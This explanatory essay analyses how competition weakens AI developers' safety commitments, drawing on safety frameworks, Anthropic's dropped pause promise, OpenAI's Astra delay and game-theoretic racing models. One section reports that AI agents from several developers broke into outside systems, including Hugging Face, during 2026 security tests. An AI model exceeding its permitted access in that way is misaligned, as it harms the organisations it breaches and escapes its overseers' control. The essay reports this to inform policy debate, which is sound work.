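The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken several safeguards at once. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival aircraft, Boeing modified its existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing later gave MCAS more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights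 that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019.

A committee of the US House of Representatives published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in 2020. According to Barkett and colleagues' summary of the findings, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. People followed many of the safety procedures, but both organisations had come to rely on trust instead of checking.

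The Boeing and NASA cases don't show how often such pressures end in disaster, since researchers chose to study them because they ended in disaster. Many companies with tight schedules and friendly regulators never have a major accident. The inspection study avoids this problem because it covers every licensed facility in the state, but it measures small lapses rather than catastrophes.

### The most optimistic developer moves first

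Even with excellent procedures, developers would still have to estimate how risky their systems are, which is dangerous because the developer with the lowest estimate will be the most willing to go ahead.

Suppose the true chance that a new kind of system causes a catastrophe is 20%. Five equally capable developers estimate it independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the five averages about 8%. If each developer proceeds when its estimate is below 10%, each has a 16% chance of proceeding, but there is a 58% chance that at least one will.

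*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think it was harmless for the rabbits to be released.

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants what is best for all, so the curse does not depend on rivalry. Five teams with no enmity could still cause a disaster through an honest mistake, even though such teams are completely safe in the 2013 model with no information.

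The same selection can happen within a company. If everyone who put the risk above 25% resigned, the average estimate among staff would fall from 20% to about 15% without anyone changing their mind.

In practice, developers' errors are correlated, because they read the same research and use similar tests. If half of the variance in their errors were common to all five, the lowest estimate would average about 12% instead of 8%. Shared error weakens the curse, but it could also make all five too optimistic at once.

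A sensible developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking why nobody else has gone ahead, and treating their restraint as evidence that it has underestimated the risk. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* models this with people who each get a private signal about whether a project is good. If 15 people have signals that are right 75% of the time and each follows their own signal, at least one will go ahead with a bad project 99% of the time. If they all reason correctly, the chance falls to about 43% by the paper's formulas, but the group also misses 18% of good projects. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

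Developers in a race are poorly placed to make this correction. A developer with a low estimate has a reason to believe it, because the first to move may win a prize. The developer also can't tell whether its rivals are holding back because they are worried or because their systems aren't ready.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people often use the idea of the curse to stop others from doing useful things. Bostrom and colleagues' model supports part of this objection. When a project is good, it helps that one confident person can go ahead despite others' doubts, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would let the most pessimistic person block it. For most products, society can let the optimists go ahead, but the argument for waiting is much stronger when a mistake would be irreversible and harm everyone.

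The voting result suggests that developers should pool their estimates of danger before any of them acts. In the 2013 model, teams are more reckless when they know each other's capabilities, but that result concerns knowledge of who is ahead, not evidence about what could go wrong. Developers could share test methods, near misses and risk estimates without disclosing how soon their next model will be ready, although a detailed account of a dangerous fault will often reveal something about the system that had it.

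## Have AI developers kept their safety commitments under competition?

Developers have a fairly good record on immediate safety commitments but a poor one on harder commitments that lay further ahead. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards its policy called for, and in August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model, as its policy required. But by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to being too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of expert ratings.

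### How a safety framework works

Developers make these commitments in safety frameworks, which state the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts thirteen organisations with a framework by October 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new routes. A new model goes through four steps:

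1. OpenAI runs automated tests, and adds work by human experts if it needs more evidence.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has reached a threshold.
3. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.
4. The group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

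Pressure to release a model could affect both the judgement about the threshold and the leaders' decision. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the group. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) is even more critical.

### What the frameworks allow when a rival is less careful

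Several frameworks let a developer consider what its rivals have released. The table's entry for Anthropic comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the entry for OpenAI comes from its April 2025 framework. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from Williams and colleagues and describe the position in October 2025. These three developers have all published or updated frameworks since their first versions, so their entries may be out of date.

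| Developer | May it lower its safeguards if a rival's model is as dangerous and less protected? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It promises to keep its present safeguards whatever rivals do. Most of the stronger ones it recommends for future models depend on rivals. |
| OpenAI | Yes. It "could adjust accordingly", but must announce this and stay more protective than the rival. |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security if public models with weaker security are about as capable. |
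| Meta | In effect, yes. A model is "critical" only if the harm would not happen without "this particular model". |
| xAI | Not among the six developers found to compare their risks with those of rivals' models. |

xAI has no such clause, but it has little need for one, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the company had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

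OpenAI defends its clause by arguing that strong safeguards on a dangerous model can do less to reduce the danger once a similar model is available with weak ones. This is reasonable for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can choose the least protected model. It works badly for accidents, as Williams and colleagues point out, because these probably increase with the number of users. Suppose that without a certain safeguard, a fault harms one user in a million. A careless rival that omits the safeguard harms 10 of its 10 million users. If a developer with 100 million users then drops it too, another 100 people are harmed.

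A developer would also have to know that its rival's model is as capable and less protected. Companies keep many of their safeguards secret, and they struggle to measure even their own models. Even if every comparison were right, small increases in risk could compound. Ten successive increases of 5%, each of which might look acceptable, would raise the total risk by 63%.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. But the least careful developer can still lower the others' safeguards almost to its own level, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model. OpenAI's public posts about Astra do not invoke the clause.

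### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how the promise changed. The 2023 version already had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened this exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and many people went on thinking the promise was unconditional.

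Anthropic made smaller changes too. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, had to stop, the same month it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Anthropic argued that theft by employees mattered little to the dangers in question. The argument may be right, but the timing looks bad, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether the company would have made the change if it could easily have met the old standard.

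Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pause promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. A RAND report had described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

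These reasons all involve competition. The policy now includes the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected a competitive problem, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Similarly, developers in the race models can cut safety because they expect their rivals to.

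Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund share some of this concern, arguing that a broken pause promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a report admitting that the risk is too high will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

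On balance, however, they prefer the new version. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It also took on new duties, including a public report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

One argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Strict rules do have this weakness, but developers don't always give in to the temptation. OpenAI faced a similar one with Astra six months later and declared that the model had reached the threshold.

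What remains of the pause promise applies only to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that the danger is contained, unless it loses its lead.
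- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The first commitment makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead, as in the 2013 model, and the second would suit a stag hunt. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

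### Shorter tests and late reports

Pressure to release models can shorten safety testing, and developers' safety frameworks rarely specify how long testing must last. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had squeezed testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers now had days to examine OpenAI's new models, whereas some had had six months to test GPT-4. The Decoder noted that OpenAI updated its framework shortly after these reports.

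Shorter tests can be as good as longer ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and a machine can run in an hour what once took a team weeks. But some questions take time to answer however many computers a company has. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with dangerous biology. Anthropic found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The pace of releases made the trial less useful, even though nobody shortened it.

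Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. People were therefore using the model before outsiders could check Google's test results, though the delay does not show that Google skipped its own tests.

These cases fit the claim that competition shortens testing, and the people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competitive pressure. But the evidence is a handful of press reports, mostly based on unnamed insiders and mostly about one company. Developers could settle the question by publishing how many days they spend testing each model, but none does.

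### What OpenAI did after its agents broke out

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In the most serious case, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Little economic damage resulted, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe.

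OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response:

- Immediately after the incident, it stopped runs on its research computers in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let them resume case by case under tighter controls.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
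- It held back its largest planned run of such training for longer, while it did smaller runs and looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended.
- It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its strongest models use tools. OpenAI estimates that this takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors.

On 7 August OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, so the company stopped internal work that did not meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over its cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)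 confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and reported that the large training run had restarted on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra in September.

This is the best evidence so far that a safety framework can slow a developer in a close race. The delay lasted only weeks, but OpenAI accepted it while competing with Anthropic for the same customers. OpenAI also paid for monitoring that it had not previously thought necessary.

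*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists explanations that cynics might offer for OpenAI's restraint. The company may have wanted to cut spending before selling shares, may have run short of computing power, or may have hoped to keep newer competitors out. None of these fits the details very well. A company short of computing power would be unlikely to add a monitoring system that needs so much of it, and OpenAI moved its safety research to the new secure environments first. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure, so some restraint was in its commercial interest too.

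The episode also exposed gaps in OpenAI's preparation. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. When it rated Astra Critical, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version, and two weeks earlier it had described a broader revision as still to come. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

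Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. But the US government imposed other restrictions in 2026. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. Counting withheld models would therefore overstate how cautious the companies chose to be.

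### Letting outsiders in

Most of this record comes from the developers, who decide what to publish. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company follows its own safety rules. According to *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published in October, six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with four organisations, including METR. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

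METR's October review of part of an Anthropic risk report shows why outside access matters. Anthropic introduced these reports when it dropped the pause promise. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing material withheld from the public, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

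That is a serious criticism of the new policy. Limited capability becomes less reassuring with every new model, and Anthropic has replaced its promise to stop with one to report. The policy protects the public only if those reports show when the danger has become too high.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators. The table gives the results for five of them.

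| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Plans for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face incident or what OpenAI did afterwards. They also depend on how the experts weighed very different kinds of evidence. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the gaps between their grades.

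Even the company with the highest grade has attracted strong criticism. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web) describes a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and dated 18 November. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned in September for a similar reason. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

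Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a second essay in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as admitting many mistakes but saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. This does not really answer the charge, because a company can give up a lot for safety and still be racing toward something it considers very dangerous.

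### What was competition's fault?

Barkett and colleagues' test of whether a policy change follows new safety findings or a competitor's moves helps separate the effects of competition from other causes. OpenAI's measures in August 2026 followed findings about its own agents and model. Its 2025 clause on rivals is plainly about competition, but there is no sign that the company has used it.

Anthropic's rewrite is harder to attribute to competition alone. By the company's own account, competition was a central reason, but the poor state of testing and the lack of regulation mattered too. Even without rivals, Anthropic might have abandoned the promise because it found the thresholds too vague and the highest security standard out of reach. But it would have lacked its main argument against acting alone, which was that pausing would hand the lead to less careful developers.

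The break-ins are weak evidence about competition, because a monopoly could make the same mistakes. In Meta's case, the model reached the internet because an independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Competition may have made such mistakes more likely by discouraging the slow and costly work of isolating and monitoring every test. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, and raising the security standards of its research environments after the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In the race models, developers skimp on precautions like these, but any company might put them off until something goes wrong, especially if a run of tests without an accident has made weak precautions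 seem normal.

### Can companies compete to be safer?

Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a safety practice is possible and market forces push its rivals to adopt it. In recruitment, for example, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

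There is some evidence beyond Amodei's own experience that other developers follow when one adopts safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and some companies later added similar filters to block help with biological weapons. The principles behind these policies also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. The agreements with outside evaluators look like another case, since OpenAI announced its own about two months after Anthropic made its commitment. But OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face incident, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive.

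Imitation can also lower standards. Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals are careless in October 2024. Google DeepMind added a condition about other companies' behaviour in February 2025, and OpenAI did the same in April. This sequence does not prove that they copied Anthropic, and Google DeepMind removed its most explicit wording in September 2025. But if a careful company influences others when it tightens its policy, it probably also influences them when it loosens it.

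Mowshowitz objects that by staying at the frontier to influence other companies' safety, Anthropic pushes them to build powerful systems faster as well as more carefully. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, and he notes that a company could set an example from second place. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices because they think it will help them get hired.

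Competition on safety seems to work best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can easily copy, such as publishing a framework and probably letting in evaluators. It has had little visible effect on xAI, whose grade fell to an F while Anthropic stayed at the top of the ratings. Anthropic's own policy shows a limit of this competition. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match it, provided the cost is comparable, but "will not necessarily delay" its models to do so. A company that pauses loses part of its lead, and no developer has promised a similar effort to match a rival's pause.

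## When can rivals slow down together without being forced to?

At an event in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would call for a pause if he could be sure that all his rivals would join it. Dario Amodei, speaking at the same event, agreed that a joint slowdown would be better for the world but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites both remarks.

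In their next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published that September, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without such an agreement. Whether they would depends on how dangerous racing is compared with what each company gives up by slowing down, and on how soon each would notice the other speeding up.

### A race against a safety threshold

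In the September model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, also between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the hazard rate rises with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means staying at the threshold by moving at speed g.

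A firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where α is the return to its own progress and β is the harm from its rival's. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| What the firms do | Growth rate of this firm's profit |
|---|---|
| Both race | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Both pace | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| This firm paces and its rival races | 1 − 1 = 0 |

A firm loses 0.5 in growth if it slows down together with its rival and 1.0 if it slows down alone. In general, these losses are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, respectively. The loss is smaller in a joint slowdown because the rival's slower progress also does less harm.

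In return, a firm that slows down avoids some of the hazard. The hazard changes as the firms move further from safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as the changing hazard does. Whether the firms can slow down depends on how the effective hazard compares with the two costs.

### Three ranges of danger

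The next table gives the value of each course of action per unit of the firm's current profit, at a discount rate of 3. Joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, and joint racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + effective hazard). The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, a discount rate of 3 is 30% a year and an effective hazard of 0.9 is 9% a year.

| Effective hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
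|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing. Joint pacing cannot last |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | Pacing. Racing by both is no longer one |

Below the lower cutoff of 0.5, joint pacing breaks down because either firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff. When the firms start level, one that races at full speed can never fall behind, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much profit. Each firm will race if that guaranteed payoff is worth more than pacing.

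Between 0.5 and 1.0, a firm benefits on balance from slowing down only if its rival slows down too, so each firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. This is a stag hunt, except that the firms adjust their speed continuously instead of choosing once.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the problem with an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader has reached the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The rival then keeps racing, so the leader has to race too. Slowing down is therefore worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so it races. If the rival would instead pace after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370, and the leader would choose it.

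Everyone else has much more at stake than the gap between 0.3396 and 0.3448. In this example, the hazard rises steadily with distance from safety, and a joint race has about an 80% chance of ending in disaster within one unit of time, compared with zero under joint pacing. The firms discount the future heavily, so they give little weight to most of that danger, which comes later.

Above 1.0, a leader on the safety threshold would gain from slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race.

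The theorem concerns strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. Firms could also respond to what their rivals did earlier, by pacing until anyone speeds up and then racing forever. As long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, the threat of racing forever can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing. The threat is believable because racing is a reasonable response to a rival that races. Similar conditional strategies failed in the evolutionary model of a race for one large prize. This one works because profit arrives continuously, so a firm that speeds up still has a lot to lose.

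When one firm is ahead in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader has to let it. Joint pacing begins once they are level. The follower has good reason to hurry, because a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait. By contrast, under Anthropic's current policy, one of its two promises to delay a very capable model lapses if the company loses its lead.

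Two firms can also cooperate by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold. Under some conditions, both earn more this way than they would by pacing, but the public bears a risk that pacing avoids.

### Why more danger makes restraint easier

A more dangerous technology can be easier to control, because slowing down lets a firm avoid more danger. If the effective hazard is 0.4, the firms race and accept the risk. If it is 1.1, they can pace with no risk at all, and each has a selfish reason to slow down even if its rival doesn't.

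A moderate safety improvement could therefore leave the public worse off. Suppose a new safeguard makes it less dangerous to be a given distance ahead of the safety threshold, lowering the effective hazard from 1.1 to 0.9. It is then an equilibrium again for both rivals to race. If the hazard fell further, to 0.4, lasting restraint would be impossible. A large enough reduction in danger makes even a race safe, so this is not a reason to reject safeguards.

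The effect also depends on whether slowing down removes the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model it does, because safety eventually catches up. *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, discusses a case where the danger already created is permanent. A firm then continues as long as its own progress raises profit faster than the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard.

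Suppose progress raises profit at 50% a year, the discount rate is 10%, and each further year of development adds 20 percentage points to the permanent hazard. The firm compares its 50% profit growth with the added hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. If the existing hazard is 10% a year, that ratio is 0.2/0.2, or 100%, and the firm stops. If the existing hazard is 40%, the ratio is 0.2/0.5, or 40%, and the firm carries on. A company that thinks disaster is likely whatever it does has little future profit to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect.

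Similarly, in the September model, both firms prefer to race if they start too far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be too dangerous in the meantime. In the worked example, this happens at a distance of about 0.65. Two racing firms would reach that distance after 1.3 units of time if they survived, so restraint is easier to begin early.

Patience also helps rivals slow down, because the worst danger in a race comes later. If the unit of time is ten years, lowering the discount rate from 30% to 20% a year would raise the effective hazard in the worked example from 0.9 to about 1.12. This is above the upper cutoff, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium. A company that needs revenue this year to pay for its computing contracts is probably closer to the 30% case.

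Faster safety progress has two opposing effects on the incentive to pace. It lets a firm that keeps to the safety threshold move faster, so pacing sacrifices less speed. It also makes racing less dangerous, because racers pull ahead of safety more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as large, so faster safety progress favours pacing on balance. In the worked example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2 but lowers the effective hazard only to about 0.26, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

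But faster safety progress doesn't always have this result. If the hazard rose less than half as steeply with distance from safety (a slope of 3 instead of 6.4), racing and pacing would both be equilibria at g = 0.5, and would remain so however close g came to 1. What a firm loses by slowing down and the danger of not slowing down would shrink together. Even if more safety research could leave firms with little to lose by pacing, two firms that expected each other to race would still race.

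### When progress is hidden

The results so far assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately, but real developers use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and produces no profit or danger.

A firm that breaks from pacing can now race for a period L before anyone knows, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival can then retaliate but cannot take the lead away. A longer detection lag makes cheating more profitable, so in the middle range of danger pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. Below that range, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above it, pacing survives at any lag, because a firm would want to pace even if its rival were racing.

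The maximum lag varies enormously. Suppose the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as the leading model passes the safety threshold, and keep the other numbers, with ten years as the unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% a year | About 5 months |
| 7% a year | About 2 years |
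| 9% a year | About 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

A few months of secrecy would make pacing fail only if the danger were barely high enough to justify pacing. If the danger were 9% a year, the firms could hide their work for six years and still keep to the pace. The parameters are invented, so the six-year figure shouldn't reassure anyone, but secrecy and low perceived danger clearly worsen each other's effects on pacing.

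The lag model probably understates how useful a hidden model is. AI that does AI research can speed up work on its successor before any customer sees it, so a cheating firm's lead could grow faster than L(1 − g). The lag model also assumes that hidden models are harmless, which is doubtful because several developers' agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. If hidden models are dangerous, cheating is less attractive because the cheater bears the risk sooner, though its rival unknowingly bears that risk too.

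Detecting a rival's stop faster isn't always better when the firms also distrust each other. In the July model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm either race or stop for good, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival might be irrational and never stop. In their example, the discount rate is 0.1 and racing carries a disaster hazard of 1 per unit of time, which is a 63% chance of disaster in the first year if the unit is a year. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

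- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, it is an equilibrium for rational firms to stop at once. It is also an equilibrium for them to race until disaster.
- If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- If it takes less than about 7 months, a rational firm is willing to stop first when it thinks its rival is likely enough to hold out otherwise.

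The option to wait and see makes stopping harder when news of a rival's stop arrives at an intermediate speed. If news is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped would spend years in great danger, so it may as well stop when it expects its rival to. If news is quicker, waiting adds little danger, so each firm waits for the other. Only when news is faster still can the firm that stops first count on a prompt response.

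Trust as low as an 8% chance is enough only because the alternative is almost certain ruin within a few years. With more trust, fast detection looks much better. If each firm thought its rival had a 50% chance of being rational, and news took about ten weeks, the chance that two rational firms never stopped would be at most 0.4%. So faster monitoring can hurt, but only in a fairly narrow set of cases.

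### Is it safer to know how capable a rival is?

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues seems to contradict this, since its teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that part of the model's argument against openness depends on how much luck there is in the race.

In their model, learning a rival's capability has two effects. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little to gain from cutting safety. Rivals that discover they are close take fewer precautions, as in the 2013 model. When a small lead decides the race, the second effect is larger, so it is safer for each rival to know only its own capability. When luck matters more, the first effect is larger, because even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, while a weak rival that can't see how far behind it is keeps taking risks.

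Keeping teams from knowing their rivals' capabilities does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even when luck plays no part. In the main example, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities are spread between 0 and 1.44. If the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5%, whether teams know everyone's capability or only their own. If teams didn't know their own capability either, the risk would fall to 20%, but a developer that tests its models can't choose to be that ignorant.

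Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical races by what the rivals knew and how far apart they were.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear weapons programme (low risk) | Race for intercontinental missiles (high risk) |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race (high risk) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

During the missile race, Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40, and it discovered that the Soviet Union had four. On this account, accurate information would have calmed the race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States revived its delayed satellite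 project and launched a satellite four months later.

These examples are suggestive at best. The United States learned in 1961 that it was well ahead, but it kept building and had over 1,000 missiles by 1965. South Africa is an odd example of a small gap, since the established nuclear powers were far ahead of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose the cases to illustrate their model, and other cases might have fitted it less well.

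The model's implications for AI depend on whether the race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and progress is fairly predictable. Much of frontier AI fits that description, because developers improve known methods with more computing power. High decisiveness would be a reason for caution about publishing who is ahead.

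However, both this model and the 2013 one let each rival choose its safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is close can use that knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. It can't reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a team can do both, but not if progress is hidden. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because each side can make its behaviour depend on the other's.

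*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have an incentive to keep the deal without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range.

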